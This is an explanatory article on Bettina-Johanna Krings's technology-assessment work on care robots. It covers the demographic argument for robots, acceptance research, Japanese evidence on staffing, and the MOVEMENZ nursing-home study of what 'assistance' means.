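# Bettina-Johanna Krings on the ethics and technology assessment of care robots

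## Who is Bettina-Johanna Krings, and what are care robots meant to solve?

Bettina-Johanna Krings is a sociologist and senior researcher at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany. Krings also lectures at KIT and works mainly on technology's effects on work, human-machine interaction, and the methods of technology assessment. Since 2012, Krings has also written about care robots, which are machines designed to help care for old, ill or disabled people or to support their carers. Most of these texts have co-authors, most often Nora Weinberger, a senior researcher at ITAS since 2007 who works on health technology and ways of involving citizens in its development.

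Krings and colleagues object to the usual order of work, in which engineers build a device first and researchers then study how to get old people to accept it. They do not reject machines in nursing homes.

### Technology assessment and ITAS

Technology assessment (TA) studies the likely social effects of a technology, often while engineers are still developing it, in order to inform policy and design. In the 1970s and 1980s, TA researchers asked how industrial robots would change factory work and the labour market, and whether they were profitable for firms. A 2001 German study by Thomas Christaller and colleagues extended this work to robots in society at large. Two of its sixteen recommendations concern care: robots should be used there only as tools or technical assistance, and patients should be able to veto the use of robots that make their own decisions. TA typically produces non-binding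 advice of this kind.

ITAS does such work for public funders, among others. Krings's first text on care robots, *ITA-Monitoring „Serviceroboter in Pflegearrangements“* (Krings, Böhle and colleagues, 2012), came out of a project in which the Federal Ministry of Education and Research paid ITAS and a partner institute to find neglected topics for future studies. Outside experts rated the topic "living with robots in the private home" as very urgent, but pointed out that several TA studies of robots already existed and that nearly all of them started from the machine. The ministry then asked ITAS to check whether this was true and, if so, to draft research questions that started from need. The ministry was also funding assistance technology for old people at the time, so the criticism came from within the research-funding system.

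Other ITAS work takes place in care settings. *Technology or practices of care first?* (Krings and Weinberger, 2025) draws on four projects, including MOVEMENZ (2014–2015), on the mobility of people with dementia in a nursing home, and QuartrBack (2015–2018), which produced a tracking device for people with dementia.

### The argument for care robots

Supporters of care robots usually argue from demography. Krings and colleagues set out the argument roughly as follows, in order to question it. People live longer, and the older they are, the more likely they are to need care. Relatives, mostly children and partners, provide most care today, but there will be fewer younger people for each old one. Too few people enter the care professions to make up the difference, so supporters conclude that machines should do part of the work.

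Advocates of care robots usually make two further promises. A machine that fetches things or watches for falls could let someone live independently at home for longer, and carers who no longer push trolleys down corridors could use that time to sit with residents.

The argument is official policy in Germany. In its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung der Pflegeversicherung*, a draft law to reform long-term care insurance, the federal government writes that the need for professional care keeps rising and that the system can meet part of it only inadequately. It lists too little use of technology that relieves staff among the weaknesses of care providers. ntv's *Pflege 2030* (2026), a news report from Bavaria, uses the same reasoning to introduce the technology in a nursing home: there are too few skilled staff, the number of people who need care is growing, and high tech is now supposed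 to help.

Some supporters want robots to do more than relieve care workers. *Nachts übernehmen Roboter* (2026), a report from a trade meeting in Düsseldorf, describes a robot manufacturer that wants people and machines to work together by day and robots to take over at night, because care providers can hardly find staff for nights and public holidays. This is labour substitution, the replacement of human work by machines, whereas the draft law refers to relieving the people who do the work. Both proposals respond to the same staff shortage, but under the manufacturer's plan a resident who wakes at night would be attended by a robot instead of a person.

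The roboticist Alexander König of the Technical University of Munich puts the case most starkly. He suggests in the ntv interview *In Zukunft heißt es vielleicht* (2026) that the choice may one day be between a robot and no care at all. A robot that does worse than a good carer may still do better than nobody, so the argument depends heavily on whether there would really be nobody, or whether better pay, other working hours or other forms of housing could make human care available.

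### What counts as a care robot

The term covers very different machines, and German texts often use the broader word "service robot".

Lifting robots do the heaviest physical work. The standard example is RIBA (Robot for Interactive Body Assistance), a Japanese prototype intended to lift and carry people in elderly care. Krings and colleagues note that RIBA regularly sets off heated debates among researchers and the public.

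Transport and drinks robots move things rather than people. The German project WiMi-Care placed a driverless transport vehicle in a nursing home for fourteen days, along with an assistance robot that offered residents water. The project team reported that the vehicle clearly relieved the staff. Residents let the drinks robot speak to them and took a glass when they wanted one, and those with mild dementia responded to it particularly well. The team also conceded that, in interviews, residents never seriously engaged with the idea of having new technology in their home. Two weeks is a short time, and residents may be less welcoming to a robot that stays permanently.

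Companion robots are designed for people to stroke, talk to or look after. The best known is Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal that responds to touch and sound.

Monitoring systems do some of the watching that people used to do. Telecare devices in a person's home, for example, send readings or alarms to someone elsewhere, and nursing homes can lay mats that detect a fall.

Simple aids such as walking frames are also assistive technologies, meaning devices that let people do things they otherwise could not do, or do them more easily or safely. They belong in a comparison with robots because they serve the same purposes and compete for the same money. Krings and colleagues even mention the car, without which home care services could hardly reach their clients.

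The line between robots and other devices is blurry. Krings and Weinberger count a drinking aid fitted with sensors as an assistive robot, and even electric hoists, the motorised frames that lift a person out of bed. Under a wide definition, which covers anything with sensors, moving parts and control software, a flat full of sensors is also a robot.

### What is in use in 2026

The number of robots German nursing homes use therefore depends on what counts as a robot. Electric hoists and emergency call systems were standard equipment in German care well before 2026. If hoists count as robots, as they do for Krings and Weinberger, robots have long been part of daily care.

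In the foreword to Mayert's *Langzeitpflege in der digitalen Gesundheitsökonomie* (2026), a book on the digitalisation of German long-term care, Georg Lämmlin writes that providers hardly use robots or sensor-equipped living spaces at present. Mayert finds that most providers have digitised their administration and planning to a fair degree, but far less of the bodily care itself. They still communicate with other parts of the health system almost entirely without digital means. Lämmlin expects the next large step to come from connecting these flows of information. He adds that robots have to wait because they too depend on a digital infrastructure and are of little use unconnected.

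The people who run German care also seem in no hurry to adopt care robots. *Pflege-Monitoring ja, Roboter nein* ("care monitoring yes, robots no", 2026) reports a survey by the GKV-Spitzenverband, the national association of statutory health insurers, of 977 people from all sixteen federal states between March and May 2026. It asked whether respondents knew thirteen digital technologies, how relevant they found them, and which three they would put first. As the title suggests, respondents tended to favour monitoring over robots. The survey is good evidence of what decision-makers would buy but only weakly indicates what residents want. About 70 per cent of respondents worked in organisations that provide care directly, and participants included heads of homes and nursing services as well as people from professional associations, politics and research.

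Several kinds of robot are on trial or still in development:

- Transport: as idw's *Roboter-Kollege für die Station* (2026) reported in November, a project called MuRoC is developing a service robot that handles logistics in nursing and can also interact with patients. Exhibitors in Düsseldorf showed a transport robot that drives under a hospital bed, though robot projects in hospitals often take years, according to *Nachts übernehmen Roboter*.
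- Companionship: a nursing home in Hamburg is testing Moflin, a small furry robot that reacts to voices and touch, as RTL's *Haralds Kuschelfreund ist die KI* (2026) reported in September.
- Humanoids: these human-shaped machines remain far from everyday use. König told ntv in August that the great breakthrough would not come before 2036. That is one roboticist's forecast, but it comes from someone who thinks care may need such machines.

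The most recent reports on care robots in Japan describe experiments, although the country has a reputation for being years ahead. In 2012 Krings and colleagues cited an earlier German study, which found that Japan and the United States were putting advanced service robots into practice while Europe was still running experiments. According to Reinboth (2026), in *Pflegeroboter werden uns entmenschlichen*, researchers in Japan have been trying out various machines for more than a decade, and one of the newest is AIREC, an AI-driven robot whose developers want it to change even nappies. This long record of prototypes shows persistence and public interest, but it does not show that Japanese homes rely on such robots from day to day.

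### Technology push, demand pull and the care arrangement

Krings and colleagues use three terms to describe the dispute over care robots. For example, a nursing-home resident may drink too little, which is common and dangerous in old age.

Technology push means starting from what a technology can do and then looking for uses and acceptance. For example, a team of engineers has a mobile robot that can find its way along a corridor, recognise a person and hand over a glass of water. The team looks for a task, hears about the resident, and tests whether the resident takes the water. If the resident refuses, the team considers how to make the robot more acceptable, perhaps by giving it a friendlier voice or a different height, but never questions whether to use the robot.

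Demand pull means starting from what people need and then asking whether any technology, or something else, would meet it. Someone first has to find out why the resident's glass stays full. The resident may forget to drink, dislike water, or be unable to grip the cup. Some people drink little on purpose because they fear needing the toilet at night when nobody comes. A robot could help residents who forget by reminding them to drink, but only a quick answer to the bell will help those who are afraid to drink.

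The care arrangement (in German *Pflegearrangement*) is the combination of people, institutions, money, places and devices involved in a person's care. Krings and colleagues take the concept from the social researchers Baldo Blinkert and Thomas Klie. It covers who provides care, when, how much and where, and how paid and unpaid care combine. For the thirsty resident, it includes the daughter who brings apple juice on Sundays, the evening rota, the distance to the kitchen, and the budget that determines how many carers are on duty. A drinks robot would change several of these. Somebody would have to fill and charge it, and the carer who used to bring the glass might no longer look in. British research cited in the 2012 study found that telecare systems can have a similar effect on a larger scale, splitting care into separate tasks done by different groups of people.

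Demand pull can still include robots. Krings and colleagues say explicitly that the change of perspective does not exclude technical solutions, which they want to treat as components of the arrangement. The two directions are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. The topic search that led to the 2012 study had a push path and a pull path, but it included a social need only if the searchers could find at least one technical proposal for it. Even the pull path, which was designed to begin from need, would have excluded at the start any need whose only proposed solution was more staff.

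### The main texts

- 2012 (in print 2014): the short study by Krings and colleagues. Does an ageing society need service robots in care, and what would research look like that began from people's needs?
- 2015: an introduction written with the nursing scientist Manfred Hülsken-Giesler. What do people expect new technology to change in the care of the old?
- 2018: "Assistant without Master?", with Weinberger. Under what conditions does a robot assist anyone?
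- 2019: a lecture. Does a shortage of carers justify robots, and what would they change in care?
- 2022: a chapter with Weinberger. What lies behind the promise of technology as a "care assistant"?
- 2025: the article by Krings and Weinberger. How could TA take up the ethics of care, a tradition with roots in feminist theory that starts from dependence, relationships and attention to particular needs?

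## Does a shortage of carers justify robots, and what would they change in care?

Krings and colleagues agree that Germany will need far more care, but deny that this alone shows a need for robots. The standard shortage argument rests on the assumption that only the age of the population will change, while people's health at eighty, family life, pay for care work and welfare coverage stay the same. These other conditions have all changed before, some of them through political decisions, and they can change again.

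Krings and colleagues borrow the term "demographisation" for blaming demographic change for problems that it may aggravate rather than cause. This is convenient because nobody is held responsible for birth and death rates. They point instead to political choices, such as restrictive family and labour-market policies and the state's gradual withdrawal from social insurance.

The supply of carers can also change. The number of trainees in elder care rose from 13,869 in 2005/06 to 23,684 in 2010/11. A Frankfurt study that the authors cite found that well over half of trained elder-care nurses were still in the job, or back in it, fifteen years after qualifying. It also found a "silent reserve" of people whom employers might win back. More recently, the Statistisches Bundesamt, in *Pflegeausbildung 2025*, counted 63,900 new training contracts for nurses, 8 per cent more than a year earlier and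 the third rise in a row. It also found that nursing homes in 2023 filled 93 per cent of the care posts for which they could have claimed funding. The unfilled 7 per cent may well reflect a lack of applicants, but the funding ceiling is also a political choice, and a higher ceiling would increase the measured shortage even if staffing stayed the same.

All this defeats the claim that a shortage of carers leaves no choice but robots, though it does not show that the alternatives would be enough. Krings and colleagues mention more flexible jobs for relatives, neighbourhood help and new forms of housing, but do not estimate how many hours of care these would provide.

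### How many people need care

In 2007, 2.25 million people in Germany needed care, or 2.7 per cent of the population. The share rose with age, from about 5 per cent of 70-year-olds to about 60 per cent of people over 90. Krings and colleagues cite a projection of 3.3 to 4.4 million for 2050, a wide range because nobody knows how much healthier old people will become.

Germany passed the top of that range long ago. A Bundestag paper cites the official care statistics for December 2023, which put the number at about 5.7 million. The paper also gives 5.64 million for the end of 2024, but that figure covers only people who draw benefits from the social care insurance, so it does not show a fall.

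Most of the difference comes from a 2017 reform that widened Germany's legal definition of the need for care to count cognitive and psychological limitations, such as those of dementia, alongside physical ones. *Report Pflegebedürftigkeit 2026* (2026), by Medizinischer Dienst Bund, the umbrella body of the services that assess claims, names this reform as the main reason the number of recipients more than doubled between 2015 and 2025. The health insurer BARMER, in *Massiver Anstieg bei Zahl der Pflegebedürftigen* (2025), attributes only 15 per cent of the rise from 3.0 million in 2015 to 5.7 million in 2023 to the ageing of society. On these figures, ageing accounts for roughly 400,000 of the additional 2.7 million people, and the reform for most of the rest.

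The projection and the later count therefore measure different things, so the count does not refute the projection. It does support the point that "need" depends on rules as well as on age. However, many of the people the reform added already had trouble managing before 2017, and the old definition left them out.

The larger number is also a poor guide to how many people live in nursing homes. According to AOK Baden-Württemberg's *Pflege zu Hause* (2026), 86 per cent of people who need care live at home, and relatives alone look after nearly two thirds of them. If the remaining 14 per cent applies to the 2023 count, about 800,000 people live in nursing homes, compared with 709,000 in 2007. On that estimate, the nursing-home population has grown by about an eighth, while the total has grown to two and a half times its 2007 level. A robot that pushes trolleys in nursing homes would therefore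 do nothing for most of the people counted in the total.

### What acceptance research can and cannot find out

Much of the research on care robots before 2012 was about how older people would respond to them. Krings and colleagues closely examine one such study from 2011, in which Sibylle Meyer used surveys and qualitative methods to find out whether service robots could ease the care shortage and whether people would accept them.

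Meyer's respondents liked small robots that vacuum and clean floors. They were lukewarm about robots that monitor health or coach fitness, and less keen still on robots that care for people or keep them company. They firmly rejected any plan to replace staff with machines, and nobody wanted a nursing home full of robots. Some feared becoming a "cog in the machine". They were much more willing to accept a device if it might allow someone to stay at home. Although they were unenthusiastic about robots as company, they wanted a robot, if they had to have one, to read aloud or suggest activities as well as fetch things.

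Krings and colleagues object to the study's guiding question of how to raise acceptance. Asking this takes for granted that the robot is coming, and so carries technology push over into social research. An old man may refuse a robot that brings his lunch because lunch is the only time anyone visits him. More visits or a shared table might help him, but neither would answer the question of how to make him accept the robot.

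Meyer considers it beyond dispute that robots will enter daily life on a large scale, and proposes factors that would promote their acceptance. Meyer also proposes a code of conduct for social robots that covers politeness, patience and discretion. Krings and colleagues reply that such work leaves out how the care shortage arose, including changes in families, women's employment and social policy.

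The criticism is fair to the recommendations but somewhat harsh on the research. Meyer recorded the rejections plainly and concluded that robots should not replace human labour. Krings and colleagues take much of their evidence about old people's fears from Meyer. Acceptance research can evidently produce unwelcome findings, but researchers seldom ask people whether they would prefer a robot to an extra carer or a different kind of home.

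### Whose independence grows?

Supporters promise that robots will preserve old people's autonomy. In Meyer's study, autonomy means being physically able to manage without much help from others. Krings and colleagues contrast this with the older philosophical sense, which they trace to Kant, of using one's own understanding and acting on one's own will. A woman who cannot wash herself can still be autonomous in Kant's sense if she decides when she washes and who helps her. Another woman may manage alone with her devices but have little say over how she lives. Under the physical definition, she gains autonomy whenever a visit becomes unnecessary, even if she looked forward to it.

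The authors also suspect that much of the new independence would go to relatives and staff. They call the wish for relief entirely legitimate, since care overburdens many families. But relieving a daughter is different from giving her father autonomy, and a father who says he wants to manage alone may mean that he does not want to be a burden. Residents and staff also wanted different things from a robot in a small nursing-home survey that Krings and colleagues report. Residents wanted it to put them in touch with the doctor, remind them of their medicines and help them out of chairs, while staff preferred one that would remind residents to drink and escort them to meals.

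Krings and colleagues think robots might lead to fewer visits, and that loneliness could follow. Supporters expect the reverse, because robots could make it easier to reach friends and family online. The 2012 study has no data to settle the matter, and Krings and colleagues concede that such effects are hard to judge in advance. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, cite a Japanese government survey in which 32 per cent of care workers who had used monitoring robots said the devices reduced visits to residents' rooms. That could mean that staff wake fewer residents at night, or that they have fewer conversations with them. The survey result does not show whether sons and daughters visit less.

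Maibaum, Bischof and colleagues (2021), in *A critique of robotics in health care*, found that "autonomy" can hide a disagreement even within a development project. Carers hoped that machines would take over filing and routine checks, leaving them more time to support residents. Funders understood autonomy as the least possible intervention by carers, with sensors replacing their presence. Both groups could still agree on the same list of requirements. Maibaum and colleagues argue that the meaning held by developers and administrators tends to end up in the device because they control the money and the design.

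### Relief for staff, or fewer staff?

The second promise is relief for care workers. If a robot saves every carer half an hour per shift, a care home's manager can let carers spend that time with residents or run the shift with fewer carers. The choice depends largely on the budget, which is why Krings and colleagues discuss labour substitution together with the finances of care.

They describe a sector under severe cost pressure, in which public bodies cut funds while demanding more work, and homes pass some of the work on to relatives. Krings (2019), in *Digitalisierung als Technisierung der Pflege*, a lecture to a women's health association, traces part of this pressure to hospital finance. German hospitals once received a daily rate for each patient and now receive a flat sum per case, so they earn more by discharging people quickly. Digital records suit this system. The software needs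 standard codes for diagnoses, tasks and results, and managers can use carers' coded records to calculate how many minutes the work ought to take. In their 2015 introduction, Krings and Hülsken-Giesler discussed the hope that technology would relieve carers and make their work more efficient, two aims that can easily conflict under a tight budget.

Care workers are in a weak position to resist. According to Krings and colleagues, well over 90 per cent of care staff are women, many of them in part-time, low-wage or marginal jobs. Paid care grew out of housework and voluntary work, and the authors think its low pay and standing still reflect that origin. The empathic part of care, such as noticing that someone is frightened, waiting, or finding the right tone, is also hard to standardise. An employer who pays only for tasks that can be counted may easily conclude that a machine able to do those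 tasks can do the job.

Carers tend to welcome technical help, according to the studies that Krings and colleagues cite, and some nursing scholars hope it will raise the profession's standing. Krings and colleagues reply that much of the strain comes from how managers organise the work. They argue that burnout in dementia care often has more to do with work organisation than with the patients. Where that is true, a robot that entertains patients will not resolve the burnout.

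### Relationship, bodily contact and dignity

In the 2019 lecture, Krings contrasts the functions that digital devices perform with relationship, the human need for bodily contact with another person, and dignity. When a resident is washed, for example, the function is clean skin, which a machine could in principle deliver, but a carer also touches and talks to her, and may notice a bruise. Krings worries that a society devoted to performance and economy limits the time for such encounters. The lecture also lists uses for machines in logistics and mobility, so it does not reject them altogether.

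Washing is also the case that fits the contrast worst. Krings and colleagues themselves relay reports from Japan that old people accept fully automatic washing stations and toilets with sensors fairly readily, because no stranger has to see or touch their bodies, and that they feel less helpless as a result. Europe had no comparable studies, but Meyer's interviews largely confirmed the impression. For someone who is ashamed to be naked in front of a young carer, being washed by a machine preserves dignity better than bodily contact does.

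This does not make the washing machine right for everyone. A resident whom nobody else touches all week may miss being washed by a carer each morning, even if it caused shame. Carers seem more protective of such contact than some of the people they wash. Eggleston and colleagues cite a review in which nursing staff accepted robots for heavy or indirect work but had stronger concerns about bathing, feeding and companionship. The choice rarely arises, even in Japan, where fewer than 3 per cent of the nursing homes in their 2017 sample had a robot for bathing support. The lecture's three contrasts work best as questions about a particular person and task. They do not establish that machines threaten dignity in general, because evidence from the 2012 study itself contradicts that claim.

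### What happened to staffing in Japanese nursing homes

Japan offers the best available test of the worry that robots will replace carers. Eggleston and colleagues examined 857 nursing homes from a 2017 survey and found that 26 per cent used at least one robot. Japan's official definition of a robot is broad, covering any device that senses, decides and acts. The most common kind were monitoring devices, which alert staff when a resident leaves the bed or falls and were used in 14.9 per cent of homes. Robots that help staff lift people were used in 7.7 per cent.

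Comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because homes that buy robots may be better run or shorter of staff. The economists therefore used differences in public subsidy. From 2015 some prefectures, Japan's regional authorities, paid part of the price of care robots, typically half of it up to about 1,000 dollars per robot. They differed in how many robots per home they planned to subsidise. If these plans affected staffing only by leading homes to adopt robots, the economists could use them as an instrumental variable, estimating the robots' effect from the staffing differences associated with the plans. To support this assumption, they show that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets.

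By this method, robot adoption led to 28 per cent more care workers, 39 per cent more nurses and about 26 per cent more staff overall. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to call staff retention a problem. *Health Affairs Review* published the study on 6 August 2026. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026) presents it as evidence that robots increase employment without displacing workers.

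The evidence supports a weaker claim. The whole increase was in non-regular staff, who have flexible contracts, fewer benefits and often part-time hours. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of about twelve per home, while the estimate for regular staff was slightly negative and not statistically significant. The survey did not record hours, so Eggleston and colleagues concede that homes may have replaced full-time workers with several part-timers without changing the total amount of work. This is plausible, since it is hard to see how a home could have paid for a quarter more labour when the state fixes prices, the homes were nearly full and robots had no significant effect on revenue growth. The plain comparison, though limited as evidence, showed only 3 to 8 per cent more staff in homes with robots.

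Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) found a much smaller association in a related study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, based on surveys of Japanese homes in 2020 and 2022. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with 3 per cent more caregivers, or about 1.2 people per home. As robots did more of certain tasks, staff put more of their effort into what they call "human touch" tasks. Homes with more robots also used fewer restraints and had fewer cases of bed sores, although robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls. These correlations may arise because better homes buy more robots, but they are also what one would expect if staff used at least some of the time saved to care for people.

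The Japanese evidence counts against the fear that robots will replace carers in nursing homes. Concerns about pay and standing remain, since the added jobs were the less secure ones. The findings also may not apply to Germany. Every home in the 2017 sample was non-profit by law, and Japan has an acute shortage of care workers, so managers had little reason to dismiss anyone. Krings and colleagues warned in 2012 against transferring results between countries without considering their institutions. Most of these robots were sensors or lifting aids, and nobody has yet been able to measure how staffing would change with a machine that could take over a night shift.

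### Why the idea persists

If old people are unenthusiastic about care robots and the shortage of carers does not make them necessary, governments' continued funding needs another explanation. Krings and colleagues point to the way researchers frame the problem. Maibaum and colleagues look more broadly at politics, the history of care and the habits of engineers.

They argue that robots became attractive in European innovation policy because the machines seemed to serve growth and industry as well as old people, whom policymakers had begun to see as a "silver" market. Since the late nineteenth century, administrators in German elder care who want cheaper care have clashed with carers who want better care. Robots are supposed to provide both, so the two sides can easily agree on them before anyone has shown that they work.

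The engineering part rests on fieldwork in five projects. In one test, a robot was supposed to bring old people a bottle of water from the fridge, but it could not open the door. The test subjects, one of them with a walking frame, had to get up, walk three metres, put the bottle on the robot's tray and sit down again so that the robot could bring it to them. Maibaum and colleagues acknowledge that failures are normal in a first test, but they argue that the team had turned help at home into a technical task and then continued with it after it had stopped helping anybody. The project counted as user-centred, so consulting users does not by itself prevent this.

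Maibaum and colleagues conclude that care robotics in its current state "is not a solution at any level". That is too sweeping if bed sensors and lifting aids count as robots. In a 2020 survey of more than 700 Japanese care home managers by Eggleston and colleagues, over 85 per cent agreed that lifting robots reduce the physical burden on staff. The conclusion is more convincing for the autonomous humanoid machines that Maibaum and colleagues mainly have in mind.

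Krings and colleagues expect real benefits from care technology such as electric wheelchairs that steer around obstacles. They also think that robots designed to respond to emotions could make new kinds of therapy possible for people with dementia or depression, provided that nobody uses them simply to replace human treatment.

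## When does a robot count as an assistant?

Supporters and critics of care robots often agree that machines should assist carers, not replace them. They agree so easily partly because "assist" is a vague word. Krings and Weinberger (2018), in *Assistant without Master?*, point out that in debates about robots, the word can mean supporting human actions, supervising them or even substituting for them. They argue that a device assists only relative to a frame of reference, meaning a defined activity, setting and set of users. Without those definitions, nobody can show that the device assists anyone.

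According to the paper's statement of contributions, Krings developed this hypothesis in the final stage of MOVEMENZ, the nursing-home project on dementia and mobility. Krings and Weinberger then developed it further from the literature and a second look at the project's data, which Weinberger analysed. The project's report already cites a 2017 text by both for the observation that talk of "technical assistants" is fashionable.

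### Two meanings of assistance in nursing

Nursing in Germany developed alongside academic medicine from the early nineteenth century, as a subordinate occupation. Nurses helped doctors treat patients, and as medical technology advanced they also began to monitor ventilators and take measures against thrombosis. A technical assistant in this medical sense extends medical care and makes staff more efficient.

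Nurses also assist in an older sense, from the Latin *assistere*, to approach or join. They stand by someone who is suffering and keep that person company. Krings and Weinberger think this idea is central to how outsiders see nursing and how nurses see themselves. A resident with pneumonia may need both kinds of help in one night. A sensor that reports a falling oxygen level assists the doctor's treatment but does nothing for the resident's fear, which a nurse might ease by sitting beside the bed.

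Care robots mostly do medical, logistical or monitoring work, but the word "assistance" also suggests welfare, companionship and empathy. Krings and Weinberger suspect that promoters of the robots benefit from this double meaning. To them, the association appears to be a deliberate way of making new technology more acceptable.

The evidence for intent is thin. They quote no advertising or funding calls and interviewed nobody who had chosen the word, and engineers also speak of assistance systems in cars, where nobody expects companionship. Wiegerling (2014), also of ITAS, gives some indirect support in *Entlastung vs. Entmündigung*. Wiegerling believes that an ageing society cannot manage humanely without assistive systems, but rejects the idea that social need alone gave rise to them. These systems also belong to "ambient intelligence", an idea from computer science. If so, some of the technology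 originated outside care, but this does not show that anyone chose the vocabulary to sell it.

### How a surgical robot became an assistant

Factory robots already work largely without human intervention. Krings and Weinberger think robots in care and medicine, at least in Europe, should assist human action instead. Their main example of the difference is Robodoc, a hip surgery robot developed in California from the mid-1990s.

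Surgical robots usually follow what engineers call the master-slave principle, in which a machine carries out a human operator's movements. But Robodoc was meant to work through its own sequence of steps with little intervention. Its makers took the idea from industry, where machines mill material more precisely than a human hand can, and applied it to bone. The German technical inspection association TÜV classed the robot as an "active medical product".

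A relatively high number of accidents followed, and the press covered them emotionally, but surgical robots stayed in the operating theatre. Manufacturers brought out later models as teleoperated systems, which a surgeon steers from a distance, and the name changed to "robot-assisted surgery". According to research that Krings and Weinberger cite, the new name made the later models acceptable.

However, the machines had changed as well as the label. A surgeon now guided the instruments, so it was clear who was in charge and what the robot was there to do. Robodoc therefore fits the thesis about frames of reference better than the suspicion that "assistance" is a marketing term. But an operating theatre is an unusually simple case, because one surgeon is in charge of one procedure on an anaesthetised patient, whereas in a nursing home several people are awake and want different things.

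### Who is the master?

Krings and Weinberger ask how technologies relate to care activities: "Who is the master and who assists?" The master of a device in a nursing home might be the resident, the carer, the doctor or the manager who bought it. The paper's title refers to the difficulty of identifying the master. An assistant without a master is a machine that people call an assistant although nobody can say whose activity it serves.

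The roles can even be reversed. In the fridge test that Maibaum and colleagues describe, the old people ended up assisting the robot.

Much of the thesis is already in the standard definition of assistive technology, which Krings and Weinberger take from a British royal commission of 1999. The definition names a user and an activity, and they add the setting and the other people in it. They also want everyone involved in a particular care setting to help define the frame of reference.

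### Two weeks in a nursing home

The evidence comes from MOVEMENZ, a project funded by the Federal Ministry of Education and Research. Weinberger and Decker (2015) explain in *Technische Unterstützung für Menschen mit Demenz?* that when the project began, companies were already selling devices for people with dementia, but the devices were not widely used. The project team wanted to find out what residents of one home needed in order to move about inside and outside it before anyone decided what to build.

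For two weeks, four or five researchers at a time sat from morning until night in a corridor where they could see the dining area, the nurses' room, the stairs, the lift and the terrace. The project's chapter on methods, *Methodologie des Projektes*, reports more than 70 hours of observation, all outside residents' private rooms. Some carers felt that the researchers were checking up on them, and trust grew only slowly.

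The team then interviewed six residents with dementia, three managers and two representatives of the community. It also held three focus groups of two and a half hours each, with six professional carers, seven volunteers and six relatives.

The researchers had chosen an open home near a small park and expected many residents to use it. But according to the summary chapter, *Zusammenfassende Ergebnisse aus dem Feld der stationären Altenpflege von Menschen mit Demenz*, only one of 50 residents went for walks alone, for 500 metres at most. Another went to the shops by herself, and three went out with relatives. The researchers saw the other 45 move only up and down the corridors.

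The team may have been too quick to conclude that residents' wish to be outdoors seemed weaker than expected. A former director of the home told the researchers that residents very much wanted to go out, but were afraid of getting lost or of falling with nobody there to help. Residents who stay indoors out of fear may have the need that the team was looking for.

### What residents, carers and relatives wanted

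Of the six residents, two could not imagine a technology that would help them, and one had no need of any. The other three were cautiously positive about devices that could help them find their way back from a walk, and a telephone with pictures of contacts instead of numbers attracted great interest. This is weak evidence of demand, because the project's results chapter, *Ergebnisse der Bedarfserhebung*, says they were reacting to technologies that the interviewers had suggested.

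The researchers observed that all but three residents relied on a wheelchair or a rollator, a walking frame with wheels. Some forgot to release the brakes and could not understand why the device would not move. Exposed brake cables and protruding wheel hubs caught on door frames and handrails.

One resident wore an emergency button around her neck that worked only within about 20 metres of her room. The first time she needed it, she was out of range and nobody came. She stopped using it, and after a fall she had to slide along on her back until someone noticed her. The button was designed as an assistive device for this situation, but whoever set its range had assumed that she would fall close to her room.

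The professional carers were open to technology if it eased routine physical work. One rejected the idea of sending in a robot to carry out orders and said instead, "I'll be there and have technical help." Another imagined a mat that would mould itself to a resident's body at bedtime while the carer stood by and adjusted it. The carers hoped to be calmer and to have more time for residents.

The carers wanted to stay in the room for other tasks, but they were happy for technology to replace time-consuming routines such as the regular drinks round. They asked for this small-scale labour substitution themselves.

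Lack of time also limited residents' movement. Carers pushed residents in wheelchairs because it was quicker, even when they could have wheeled themselves or walked. One worker recalled that staff had at some point restrained a woman because they didn't have time, although she could still walk well if someone went with her. A better rollator would not have helped her unless a carer was free to walk beside her.

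Relatives welcomed aids that made work easier and had practical complaints about existing ones. They wanted the brake cables moved and help lifting a rollator over kerbs. One warned that devices must not be complicated, because her mother could no longer adjust a backrest and forgot any explanation by the next day. They disagreed about satellite tracking. One found the thought of monitoring her mother horrifying, but was unsure what she would decide if her mother started wandering into the street.

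The volunteers were divided too, though Krings and Weinberger do not discuss them separately. One could not imagine any technology for people with dementia. After hearing that searchers had spent hours looking for a woman, another wanted trackers for the two or three residents known to wander off.

### The paper's four results

From this material Krings and Weinberger draw four overall results:

- Most carers regarded machines such as a care trolley as assistants, but they disagreed about a rollator with sensors that counts steps or tells its user to walk upright. Krings and Weinberger conclude that people stop seeing advanced devices as assistants when the devices serve several purposes.
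- Developers take too little account of who the users are, including their age, frailty and fears, and of the setting in which they live.
- Once a device has a clear function and an obvious benefit, people accept it fairly readily. Carers accept what relieves and simplifies their work. Participants were open even to robots, though only as a hypothetical possibility.
- Discussion of new technology should start from a careful analysis of needs. It should also settle whether a device is to act autonomously or to assist, because residents, carers and relatives expect different things.

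The carers' view of the trolley doesn't fit a simple contrast between autonomy and assistance. Krings and Weinberger class the trolley among "active" and "interactive" technologies, which choose their own programme or respond to a situation. They probably mean the self-driving trolley that developers had proposed to the carers, which would come when called and refill itself. Most carers called it an assistant, even though it would find its own way and so be autonomous in the technical sense. They seem to have cared about whose work it served, and a machine that steers itself can still serve someone else's purpose.

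### A rollator with and without sensors

The disputed rollator shows how the thesis applies. With an ordinary rollator, the activity might be walking from a bedroom to the dining room, the user a resident who is unsteady on her feet, and the setting a level corridor. The rollator assists her if she gets there more safely or easily than she would without it. It does not assist every resident. The researchers noticed that some used one out of habit or because others urged them to, and the home's operator conceded that residents may use them too often in corridors that already have handrails.

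The project team also designed a more advanced version of the rollator. Sensors clipped to the handles, bars and wheels would record steps, speed, pressure and posture and send the data to a tablet. A red light would show while the user pushed the rollator at an angle, and a green one when her posture improved by criteria a therapist had set. The device might also play spoken prompts to walk more upright or take bigger steps, and show her photographs from her life as a reward when she reached the day's target.

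This could well be assistance in one setting, where a resident who wants to exercise asks for the sensors, trains with a physiotherapist for half an hour and then has them taken off. The resident and the physiotherapist can both tell whether the training helps. The team did have such sessions in mind.

The sensors could also stay on all day to let carers check in the evening whether the resident had walked enough. In *Erkenntnisse des interdisziplinären Expertenbeirats*, the project's expert panel objected to this use. A step count sets a standard expectation for someone whose condition changes from day to day. She may need a day of rest, and a carer can find that out only by talking to her. Used this way, the device helps carers supervise her and may not assist her at all. It could even harm her. The team itself asked whether a person with a bent back might become less steady and fall if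 told to straighten up.

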